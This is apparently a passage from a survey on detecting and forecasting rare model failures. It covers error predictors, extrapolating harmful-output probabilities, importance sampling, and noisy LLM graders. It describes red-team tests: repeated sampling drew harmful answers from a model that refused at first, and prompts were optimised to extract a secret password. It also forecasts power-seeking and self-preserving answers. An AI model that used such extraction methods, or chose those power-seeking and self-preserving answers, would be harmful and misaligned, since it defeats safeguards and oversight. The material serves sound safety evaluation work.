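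In their method, each image has a hidden score g, and its estimated chance of misclassification is 1/(1 + e^(−g)). The similarity k between two images is close to 1 if they have similar features and similar predicted labels, and close to 0 if they do not. After a person labels an image, its score becomes a fixed high value if the classifier was wrong and a fixed low value if it was right. The process then updates the scores of its neighbours. With one labelled error, the rule is

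new score = old score + k × (score of the labelled error − its old score).

Suppose that every image starts with a 1% chance of misclassification, which is a log-odds score of −4.6, and that a labelled error gets a score of 3. An image with a similarity of 0.8 to that error then gets a score of −4.6 + 0.8 × 7.6 = 1.5, which raises its estimated chance of misclassification to 81%. At a similarity of 0.1, the estimate rises only to 2%.

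The method chooses images to label in batches of 25, using an adjustable balance of estimated risk and variety, because always labelling the riskiest images could keep the search among similar images. Once it has found a failure pattern, which Nguyen and Nguyen define as a connected cluster of at least ten similar errors, it treats those errors as correct answers so that the search moves on.

They tested the method on 15 datasets of about 6,000 images each. The table gives averages over all 15.

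| Method | Share of images labelled before finding the first pattern | Patterns found with 10% labelled | Patterns found with 20% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 33% | 1% | 6% |
| Risk only | 11% | 24% | 33% |
| Risk and variety equally | 16% | 17% | 31% |
| Variety only | 36% | 0% | 7% |
| BADGE | 40% | 0% | 2% |

BADGE, an active learning method, chooses which examples to label so that retraining on them will improve a classifier. Here the classifier stayed fixed, and BADGE did worse than random labelling. The estimated risk makes the search work, because choosing for variety alone was no better than random labelling.

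However, errors were common in these datasets. The classifiers got between 9% and 26% of the images wrong, which left hundreds of errors to find in each dataset. At a 1% error rate, 6,000 images would contain about 60 errors, and a random first batch of 25 would contain none 78% of the time. Until the search finds an error, it can only avoid images similar to those already labelled as right. The search also depends on errors clustering in the classifier's own features, because finding one error does not help to find the next if each has a separate cause.

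Labels from such a search cannot be used directly to estimate the error rate, and the 3/n rule does not apply to them, because the search targets errors. An owner who wants both a better error predictor and a certified error rate needs a separate random sample to certify the rate.

### Learning from weaker versions of a system

Another way to get more errors is to collect them from a system that fails more often. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, using agents trained by reinforcement learning to control a simulated humanoid and drive a simulated car. One of their agents failed about once in 110,000 episodes. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

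Earlier versions of an agent, saved during training, fail much more often than the final agent. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on the record of those failures to predict whether an agent would fail from a given starting situation. They then used the network to choose situations in which to test the final agent.

Suppose that 1% of starting situations are dangerous. The final agent fails in 1 in 1,000 of these and never elsewhere, while an earlier version fails in 1 in 10 of them. In 100,000 random episodes, the final agent fails about once and the earlier version about 100 times. If a predictor learns from those 100 failures to recognise dangerous situations, the developer can test the final agent only in those situations and find a failure in about 1,000 episodes.

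The developer can also estimate the true failure rate from such a selective test. If half of 100,000 test episodes start in dangerous situations, and such situations are 50 times as common in the test as in normal use, each failure there counts as 1/50. The final agent fails about 50 times, which counts as one failure in 100,000 episodes. This estimate is right on average and much more precise than one based on a single failure found by random testing. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, this approach found failures and estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than random testing.

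The method assumes that different versions fail in related situations. It works best if the chance of failure is the difficulty of the situation multiplied by the weakness of the agent. All versions then rank situations in the same order. Han and Zhang found that mentors predict another model's errors about as well as those of the model they trained on, which suggests that image classifiers come fairly close to this.

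The assumption fails if the final agent has a weakness that its predecessors lacked, for example because it learned to drive faster. Suppose such a weakness adds another failure per 100,000 episodes, all in situations the predictor rates as safe. The 50,000 test episodes in those situations would miss the weakness about 60% of the time, and the estimated failure rate would then be half the true one. The estimate would still be right on average over many tests, but a developer usually runs only one.

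Even when the assumption holds, a weaker version's errors may predict the final version's errors poorly. Suppose an early language model gets 2,000 of 10,000 questions wrong and its successor only 100, all of them among those 2,000. A predictor that flagged exactly the early model's errors would catch all of the successor's errors, but with a precision of only 5%. That is five times the precision of choosing answers at random, and the owner could find all 100 errors by labelling 2,000 answers instead of 10,000. To tell those 100 apart from the other 1,900, the predictor would still have to learn from the successor's own errors.

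## Forecasting failures that testing has not yet shown

Weaker versions of a system can supply errors that the final version lacks, but sometimes no version has failed in testing. A developer might send a chatbot 1,000 requests for dangerous information, get 1,000 refusals, and release it to users who will send a million such requests. By the 3/n rule, the refusals show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which allows up to 3,000 failures in a million requests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people use language models so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent. Larger tests help only up to a point. OpenAI estimates how often behaviours occur by simulating deployment on realistic prompts, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), this simulation loses resolution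 when the behaviours are rare enough.

Developers can still forecast failures if some successes come closer to failure than others. They replace the right/wrong label with a risk score, a continuous measure of how close the model came to failing. For a chatbot, this can be the probability p that the model gives to a bad output. The model may refuse two requests even though p is one in a billion for the first and one in a hundred for the second.

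Many requests that a model refuses still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose its most likely next word, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they sampled 10,000 answers per request.

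Risk scores of tested inputs can help forecast how bad the worst of a million inputs will be. The forecast does not identify that input, unlike the trained error predictors described earlier, which score each input separately. It can therefore help people decide whether to release a model, but not which outputs a person should review.

### Extending a line beyond the tested inputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the highest risk scores in a test, as follows.

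1. Compute p for each of m test inputs and convert it to the score ψ = −ln(−ln p).
2. Rank the scores and give the i-th highest an estimated frequency of i/(m + 1). The highest of 999 scores then represents the 1-in-1,000 input.
3. Fit a straight line, ln(frequency) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by least squares.
4. To forecast the worst of n inputs, set the frequency to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

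The double logarithm keeps the forecast between 0 and 1 because every value of the score ψ converts back to a valid probability. If p rises from 0.01% to 3.4% as inputs become a thousand times rarer, a straight line in ln p would multiply p by about 340 again at the next thousandfold step, giving a probability above 1,000%.

Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect ln(frequency) to fall in a straight line as the score rises. For many distributions, the distribution of the highest of many draws approaches one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, which gives this straight line.

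Suppose the 1-in-1,000 input has p = 0.0001, so −ln p is 9.21 and ψ is −2.22. If ψ rises by 1 each time inputs become a thousand times rarer, a is −6.9 and b is −22.2. Each such rise divides −ln p by e, or 2.72. The last two columns of the table show the forecast if the fitted rise were 0.8 or 1.2 instead of 1.

| Input | ψ | −ln p | p | p if ψ rises by 0.8 | p if ψ rises by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
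| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 9.21 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 in a million | −1.22 | 3.39 | 3.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1 in a billion | −0.22 | 1.25 | 29% | 16% | 43% |

The ten highest of 999 scores cover only a tenfold range of frequency, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The forecast for a billion inputs extends the line by another factor of a million, so even a small error in the line's slope can cause a large error in the forecast.

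Solving the same line for the frequency gives the share of inputs above a chosen level of risk. In the example, about 1 input in 14 million has a p of at least 10%. Adding up the risk over all inputs gives the average number of bad outputs, and from that the chance of at least one. If the line held for every input, a million requests with one answer each would produce 0.9 bad outputs on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 60%. Many small risks can therefore make a failure likely even if the worst single input has only a 3.4% chance of causing one.

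### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on four versions of Anthropic's Claude, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The risk score was based on the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. They used the scores from 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the smaller sample and extrapolated from that. The table gives the average forecast errors in orders of magnitude.

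| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the new requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

(The second row uses the probability of a single keyword in the harmful sentence, because the probability of the whole sentence was usually too small to reach a threshold.)

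An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest p were within one order of magnitude, so the others must have missed by more than three on average. The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate, and 86% of those that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000 were within one order of magnitude.

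In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated each request's p from the share that contained a keyword for the substance. Their forecasts of the highest p in deployment were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.47 for assuming it would equal the highest p in the test. When no request in the test had a p above 50% but one in deployment did, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% in 75% of cases.

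They also tested whether instructions that assign Claude a role, such as health assistant, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The average error rose from 0.05 to 0.14 on questions where no tested instruction had made the undesired answer more likely than the alternative, the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

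These experiments extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude. The test and deployment inputs also came from the same source, so the results don't show how well the method works when users change their behaviour after release.

### Where the forecast error comes from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse the error in the forecast of the highest score in deployment. They show that

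forecast − actual highest score = noise + curvature − missing kind + remainder.

The remainder is small for tails close to a straight line, but not for very heavy tails or for scores with a fixed upper limit.

The noise term has the same distribution for every model, apart from a scale factor, and is present even if the tail is perfectly straight. It usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 999 test scores as the 1-in-1,000 input, but the true rarity of that input is random and averages about 1 in 1,780 on a logarithmic scale. The method underestimates rarity less for lower scores, on average, so it places the top points too close together in frequency and the fitted score rises too fast as inputs get rarer.

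With ten points and a thousandfold extrapolation, the forecast is too high on average, and the average forecast for a million inputs would be about right for ten million. In the worked example, this would mean forecasting a p of about 9% for the worst of a million inputs, when the correct value is 3.4%. Other ways of assigning frequencies to the ranks can remove this bias, but individual forecasts would still scatter. With 44 test inputs and 891 deployment inputs, the typical error on a straight tail is as large as the error from misjudging the number of deployment inputs by a factor of 25.

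Curvature can bias the forecast in either direction. Suppose the line in the worked example is accurate up to one in a million, but the score then rises by only 0.5 over the next thousandfold step. The 1-in-a-billion input then has a p of 13%, so the forecast of 29% is too high. If the score rises by 1.5 instead, p is 47% and the forecast is too low.

The missing-kind term always lowers the forecast. It arises when deployment includes a rare, risky kind of input that the test happened to miss. Suppose 1 input in 100,000 uses a trick that gives the model a 90% chance of failing. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 99% chance of containing no such input, while a million deployment inputs will contain about ten. The forecast is still 3.4%, although the actual worst case is a 90% chance of failure.

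An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, described over-prediction as the typical case and as the safer direction for an error. The revised version adds evidence of under-prediction on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 prompts that the WildChat collection of chatbot conversations marks as toxic, and used the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They forecast from 44 prompts at a time, and repeated each forecast 200 times with new random draws. For all eleven models, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the actual highest probability exceeded the forecast by the following factors:

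| Model family | Factor, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) | 8, 46, 26, 26, 28, 19 |
| Gemma 3 (270 million to 27 billion parameters) | 55, 5, 34, 160, 246 |

The factors show no consistent trend with model size. They would be smaller at other deployment sizes, and 44 prompts is a small test. When Schwarzer and Niekum forecast a similar score for the smallest Qwen3 model, the forecast from 1,000 prompts was still too low on average, but the forecast from 5,000 was slightly too high. Forecasts from 5,000 prompts were also too high on average for reply length and for a classifier's toxicity ratings. Those scores appear to level off near an upper limit, but the line continues past it. The direction of the error therefore depends on the score and the test size, so a developer cannot rely on the forecast to err on the safe side.

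Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only about a third of the time. One possible reason is that they generated all the requests for a given substance from a single set of instructions, so the requests may have included fewer distinct kinds than real users' prompts do.

A better forecaster cannot make up for kinds of failure that are missing from the tests. Suppose two models behave identically on common inputs, but one fails on a trick that appears in 1 in 100,000 inputs and the other resists it. The trick will be absent from 99% of tests of 1,000 inputs, and in those tests the two models will get the same score. Any method that uses only those scores must make the same forecast for both models, so it will be wrong about at least one. As Schwarzer and Niekum put it, if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecaster that observes only common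 inputs can predict the rare scores. A developer can always assume the worst, but that assumption would apply equally to every model and would not help to choose between them.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model so that its scores on common inputs do carry this information. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment set. They fit the line to the ten highest test scores and compare it with the highest deployment scores. Training then adjusts the model to reduce

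Σ w_j × (forecast of the j-th highest deployment score − its actual value)².

The sum covers the deployment scores beyond the range of the test set. The weights w_j make each order of magnitude of deployment size count equally. A new split at every step matters because, with a fixed split, the model learned to adjust its scores on those particular inputs and did not improve on new ones.

In one experiment, a password game, the instructions to the small language model Qwen3-0.6B contained a secret password that user prompts were meant to extract. Most prompts were only moderately effective, but 0.32% contained text optimised to break the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually included none of them. In the other experiment, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. The risk score there was the agent's expected regret, the amount by which its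 reward fell short of the best possible. The table shows the factor by which each method reduced the squared error on new passwords or layouts. Calibration means correcting the forecast afterwards with a formula learned from the training inputs.

| | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Test and deployment inputs | 44 and 891 | 96 and 1,920 |
| Forecastability training | 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training and calibration | 75 | 52 |
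| Training only to lower risk | below 6 | 15 |
| Training only to lower risk, and calibration | below 6 | 26 |
| Calibration only | below 6 | 6 |

In the password game, the typical error fell from about 1.8 to 0.3 orders of magnitude. The gridworld result is weaker evidence for the method because ordinary training for a higher reward improved the forecast just as much until calibration was added.

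This training could also make a model more dangerous. If the forecast is too low, the model can reduce the error by failing less on the worst inputs, or by failing more on ordinary ones, which raises the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum prevent the second with an "improving-only mask", which lets a score influence the model's training only when the change would lower that score. In an early version of the password game without the mask, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from 11% to over 50%. Adding the mask to that version made the model safer but the forecast worse. The final version, which used the mask, new splits at every step and longer training, improved both.

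The mask does not guarantee safety, because all scores depend on the same model weights and an update that lowers one may raise another. The score also covered only the first word of the reply, so a model might lower its score by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this on a 4-billion-parameter model with 8,064 sampled replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

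In the main password experiment, the highest chance of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. A leak that unlikely hardly needs an accurate forecast, so a second version of the method is a more useful test because it changes the model as little as possible. It penalises any rise in a score above its original value, but lets a score rise back to that value if training has pushed it lower. It also limits how far training can squeeze the highest scores together, which would reduce the error without straightening the tail. This version reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on toxic prompts from WildChat, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

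Earlier attempts on the toxic prompts reduced the error much more but ruined the models. Most of their replies were then asterisks. The penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour had applied to the wrong part of the output. With the minimal-change version, the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

Training also requires scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs, which the forecast is meant to make unnecessary. The method is therefore most useful to a developer who will later need many forecasts from small tests. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on the kinds of input used in training, so the forecast could still miss a failure caused by a rare kind of input that appears in neither the test nor the training data.

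### Searching for rare failures with importance sampling

Another way to deal with rare kinds of input is to look for them, as Uesato and colleagues did when they chose risky starting situations for their agents and reweighted the failures. This method, called importance sampling, also works for language models. If P is the original distribution of inputs or answers and Q is the one used in the test, then

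failure probability = average over samples from Q of (1 if the sample is a failure, otherwise 0) × P(sample)/Q(sample).

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the answers to a single request. They altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the altered model gives it with probability 0.2. About 100 of 500 samples from the altered model will be that answer, and each counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a failure. The estimated failure probability is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, whereas 500 samples from the original model would probably have contained no failures. In their experiments, this method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach the same accuracy. They also used the estimates as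 risk scores for forecasts about new requests, so importance sampling can be used with extrapolation as well as instead of it.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, searched over inputs to estimate how often small language models of one, two or four layers would choose a particular next word on random text. The words had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They took the true values from about 4.3 billion random samples per model and type of text, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from the models' activations, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

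Importance sampling works without a straight tail, but it must find inputs that cause the failure. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero. The method also requires the probability of each input under normal use. Wu and Hilton knew these probabilities because they had designed the random text themselves, but a developer rarely knows them for real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum add that provoking many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test.

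Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often gives the rarest words an estimated probability of zero. They instead use multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if there are nine thresholds and each is passed by one in ten of the activation patterns that reach it, the final event has a probability of one in a billion. At each threshold, the method discards the patterns that fall short, then copies the rest with slight variations.

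Because the method works on activations, it does not have to find a text that triggers the failure. But it assumes a particular distribution of activations, and its estimates are biased if that assumption is wrong. Parulekar and Liu compared it with Wu and Hilton's best extrapolation method, which tends to overestimate rare probabilities. When overestimates and underestimates were treated as about equally bad, splitting was more accurate for the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally accurate for the two-layer model. If underestimates are much worse, as they might be in a safety test, Wu and Hilton's method could be the better choice.

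## When wrong labels outnumber real errors

Forecasts of failure, like trained error predictors, depend on recognising failures when they happen. For language models, an automatic grader, usually a second language model, often does this, but it makes mistakes too. Suppose the grader in the running example still marks 2% of right answers wrong, but now also misses 10% of real errors.

| | Really wrong | Really right | Total |
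|---|---|---|---|
| Marked wrong | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Marked right | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The grader labels 98% of the answers correctly, but only 90 of the 288 errors it records (31%) are real. Right answers are so common that the 2% of them marked wrong outnumber all the real errors. An owner who trusts these labels will think the model errs almost three times as often as it does, and an error predictor's training data will contain about two false examples of an error for every real one.

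### Recovering the true error rate

If the owner knows how often the grader goes wrong, simple algebra recovers the error rate. Let q be the share of answers that the grader marks wrong, f its false-mark rate (the share of right answers it marks wrong) and s its catch rate (the share of real errors it marks wrong). With a true error rate of π, q equals sπ + f(1 − π), so

π = (q − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. In the example it gives (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.9 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is the true 1%. But the numerator is a small difference between two similar numbers, so a slight mistake about f ruins the estimate:

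| Assumed false-mark rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.56% |
| 2% | 1.00% |
| 2.5% | 0.43% |
| 3% | −0.14% |

The catch rate matters much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% changes the estimate only from 1% to 1.13%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to language-model graders. They estimate both rates from answers that a person has also graded, and derive a confidence interval that allows for the limited number of those answers. Suppose a person checks 1,010 of the answers at random and finds 1,000 right and 10 wrong. The corrected error rate is then 1%, plus or minus 1.1 points by their variance formula, so the interval includes zero. Uncertainty about the false-mark rate accounts for 84% of the variance.

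The owner would have done better to ignore the grader and use only the 1,010 human checks, which give an error rate of 1% plus or minus about 0.6 points. Lee and colleagues give a formula for when their correction beats human grading alone. With a 1% error rate and a 90% catch rate, it implies that the grader's false-mark rate would have to be below about 0.7%, however many answers the grader marked.

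A safer way to use the grader is to start from the human checks and adjust them:

estimate = error rate among the checked answers + λ × (share marked wrong overall − share marked wrong among the checked answers).

This estimate has the same form as the one in *AutoEval Done Right*, with the grader's verdicts in place of the model's confidence. The best weight λ here is about 0.3, which narrows the interval from ±0.6 points to about ±0.5. The gain is small because the grader's verdicts only weakly predict which answers are actually wrong.

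The Rogan-Gladen correction has the advantage of staying valid when the doubly labelled set contains a different mix of right and wrong answers from the full set, so the owner could enrich the doubly labelled set with errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how measuring the grader once and reusing the result for every new base model can fail. Fiedler summarises a grader's quality by J, the share of right answers it accepts plus the share of wrong ones it rejects, minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

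The grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers. On mathematics questions, the figures were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same estimates of grader quality for both models made the estimated difference in accuracy confidently negative when the true difference was positive.

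The same can happen with a good grader if errors are rare. Suppose a new version of the base model halves the error rate to 0.5%, but phrases its answers in a way that raises the false-mark rate from 2% to 2.5%. The grader marks 2.94% of its answers wrong. Correcting this figure with the old rates gives an estimated error rate of 1.07%, so the better model looks slightly worse than its predecessor.

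### Why a good predictor looks poor

Wrong labels also distort an error predictor's measured performance. If its mistakes are unrelated to the grader's, the predictor with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 81 of the 90 real errors that the grader caught, and about 10 of the 198 correct answers that the grader marked as errors. Its measured recall is 91 out of 288, or 32%. Its measured false-alarm rate rises only from 5% to 5.1%, because just 10 of the 9,712 answers that the grader marked correct are real errors.

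Measured precision also stays close to true precision. The predictor flags 585 answers, of which 90 are real errors and the grader marks 91 wrong, so measured precision is 15.5% and true precision is 15.4%. They match this closely partly by luck, because the grader's misses and false marks among the flagged answers happen to cancel. But precision is generally more reliable than recall here, because only false marks on flagged answers affect it.

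*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulates this effect in radiology, where language models extract diagnoses from written reports to serve as labels. With 10,000 patients, 10% of them ill, a labeller that wrongly marked 10% of healthy patients as ill made a perfect diagnostic model appear to have a recall of 53%. The abstract gives the labeller's error as 5%, but the results give 10%, which is consistent with 1,000 real cases among 1,900 recorded ones. When 30% of patients were ill, the perfect model's measured recall never fell below 79%. Chavoshi and colleagues conclude that for rare findings, developers should design prompts mainly to avoid false positives.

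The AUROC shrinks for the same reason. Pick one answer that the grader marked wrong and one that it marked right. In 31% of such pairs, the first is a real error and the second a right answer, so a good predictor will usually rank them correctly. In nearly all the others, both answers are right and the ranking is a coin toss. Let a be the share of recorded errors that are really right, and b the share of recorded right answers that are really wrong. If the noise does not depend on the input within each class, the contamination model in Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, implies that

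measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

In the example, a is 0.6875 and b is 0.001, so the factor is 0.31. A predictor with a true AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.62 on these labels, and a perfect one would score only 0.66. Anyone who sees 0.62 might reasonably conclude that the errors are nearly unpredictable.

The table shows results for the same grader at other error rates. The recall column is for the predictor with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and the last column is for a weaker predictor with a true AUROC of 0.90.

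| Error rate | Recorded errors that are real | Measured recall | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 88% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 83% | 76% | 0.83 |
| 1% | 31% | 32% | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 9% | 0.52 |

One can invert the AUROC formula to recover the true value, but this is as fragile as correcting the error rate. An owner who assumed a false-mark rate of 2.5% would correct the measured 0.62 to 1.42, which is impossible because AUROC cannot exceed 1.

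All of these figures also depend on the predictor's mistakes being unrelated to the grader's. A predictor with a true recall of 90% would have a measured recall of 100% if it flagged every answer the grader marked as wrong, including the correct ones, and 28% if it flagged as few of those answers as possible.

### What more data can fix

Although such noise ruins the measurements, it need not ruin the training. If an answer has a chance η of being wrong, the grader marks it wrong with probability

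0.02 + 0.88η.

The chance that an answer is marked wrong rises with η, so ranking answers by that chance is the same as ranking them by their chance of being wrong. Blanchard and colleagues prove more generally that the best possible ranking is the same for noisy labels as for clean ones, as long as a + b is below 1. In the example, a + b is 0.6885, so the condition holds even though more than two thirds of the recorded errors are false. The predicted probabilities still need correcting, by subtracting 0.02 and then dividing by 0.88.

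Learning the ranking takes more data, however, because the false marks hide differences between answers. If the chance of error rises from 1% to 2%, the number of real errors doubles, but the share marked wrong rises from only 2.9% to 3.8%. When features predict errors only weakly, each graded answer carries about 27% as much information as a correctly labelled one. The 10,000 graded answers, with 288 recorded errors, therefore provide about as much information as 27 correctly labelled errors would. At an error rate of 0.1%, 100 real errors would provide only as much as about 4 correctly labelled ones. A predictor must also be flexible enough to represent the best ranking. Blanchard and colleagues cite proofs that boosting and some other standard training methods do not tolerate label noise.

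The result fails when the noise depends on the input. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 answers have unusual wording and that all 198 false marks fall on them, while real errors are as common there as elsewhere. The grader then marks 207 of these 1,000 answers wrong, and only 81 of the other 9,000. A predictor trained on these labels will learn to flag unusual wording, and against the same labels it will have an AUROC of 0.82. Its true AUROC is 0.5, because wording has nothing to do with the real errors. The grader still marks 2% of right answers wrong overall and misses 10% of errors, so those averages give no warning. More data from the same grader would only make the predictor surer of the wrong pattern. (This differs from the irreducible uncertainty in the selective gap, which would remain even if every label were correct.)

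Automatic graders make mistakes of this kind. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports that widely used implementations of two text-matching scores, ROUGE-2 and BLEU, give zero when the answer or the reference is too short. The minimum is two words for ROUGE-2 and four for BLEU. Many reference answers in common question sets are one or two words long, so the grader marks correct short answers wrong. A predictor trained on those labels could learn that short answers are errors.

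Human graders' mistakes also depend on the input. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (Gu, Masotto and colleagues, 2021) compared simulated label noise with the labels that about 50 people gave to each of 10,000 photographs. Noise from imperfect classifiers, which tend to fail on hard images, resembled the human mistakes somewhat more closely than random flipping did. In two binary classification tasks, the paper also found that the same level of noise did more damage when the classes were more unequal in size.

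Noise that depends on the input can also change which error predictor seems best. Ielanskyi and colleagues scored 14 measures of a language model's uncertainty on question sets where the models were wrong 4% to 46% of the time. One measure, the probability of the least likely word fragment in an answer, ranked in the top three in 12.5% of cases when judged by an average over several language-model graders, but in 50% when judged by the grader most favourable to it. For perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability of the fragments, the figure rose from 12.5% to 44%. A researcher could therefore make a mediocre method look good by choosing a favourable grader.

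### Errors in the answer key

Even a perfect grader will produce wrong error labels if the answer key is wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten well-known datasets and asked five people to judge each one. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, with a range from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10% for a collection of sketches.

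Northcutt and colleagues found 585 doubtful labels among the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100. In Han and Zhang's experiments with mentors, ResNet50 appeared to misclassify about 1,550 of those images. The doubtful labels equal more than a third of that number, though not all of them will have produced an apparent error. Northcutt and colleagues also found that larger models reproduced systematic labelling mistakes more often than smaller ones, and when a model reproduces a mistake in the label, its error is counted as a correct answer.

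Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned parts of fifteen benchmarks that leading models had nearly mastered. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong according to the key. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. Of 3,662 questions, they removed 662. More than half of those came from a set of questions about images, for which they rewrote all the labels. Among the other 3,062 questions, 11% were flawed, including 26 that they relabelled.

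On 8 of the 14 text benchmarks, bad questions or labels caused more than half of the models' apparent errors. The table gives three examples, with errors averaged over the models tested.

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Flawed | Apparent errors per model | Real errors after cleaning | Share of apparent errors due to flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
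| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

On SVAMP, only 23% of the apparent errors were real, a smaller share than in the running example. An error predictor trained on the original labels would mostly have learned to recognise badly written questions.

The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are outdated. The best of them, OpenAI's o1 at its highest reasoning setting, made 13 real errors on the 2,752 cleaned text questions, an error rate of 0.5%. As models improve, the flaws in an uncorrected benchmark stay the same, so they cause a growing share of the apparent errors.

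Some of the real errors followed patterns that an error predictor could have learned. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division when it was already a whole number, and did so 20% of the time when the answer was prime. Researchers who dismiss the last few percent of errors as label noise will miss such patterns.

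Cleaning can also miss wrong labels and introduce new ones. Vendrow and colleagues' method cannot find a faulty question if every model agrees with the answer key. When they compared 100 of their mathematics questions with an earlier expert revision, they found one disagreement, where an expert had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. If 1% of labels are wrong, wrong labels are as common as the errors in the running example.

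### Ways to get better labels

When errors are rare, the easiest way to correct the labels is often to have a person recheck only the answers that the grader marked wrong. In the example, this takes 288 checks instead of 10,000 and removes all 198 false marks if the person makes no mistakes. The 10 missed errors remain, but they have so little effect that the measured AUROC of the predictor would again match its true value of 0.90.

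Rechecking works less well if the missed errors have something in common. A grader might share a misconception with the base model, for example, and pass every answer that contains it. The predictor would then have no examples of that kind of error labeled as errors, and a random check of 1,000 of the answers marked right would find only about one of the 10. Comparing answers from several models, as Vendrow and colleagues did, can expose such cases if at least one model does not share the misconception.

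Using several graders reduces the noise from random disagreement. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a measured AUROC could reach 0.04 with a single language-model grader, and that averaging the AUROCs from four varied graders roughly halved it. Using more than about ten graders helped little further. Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the graders share, such as a tendency to mark down unusual wording.

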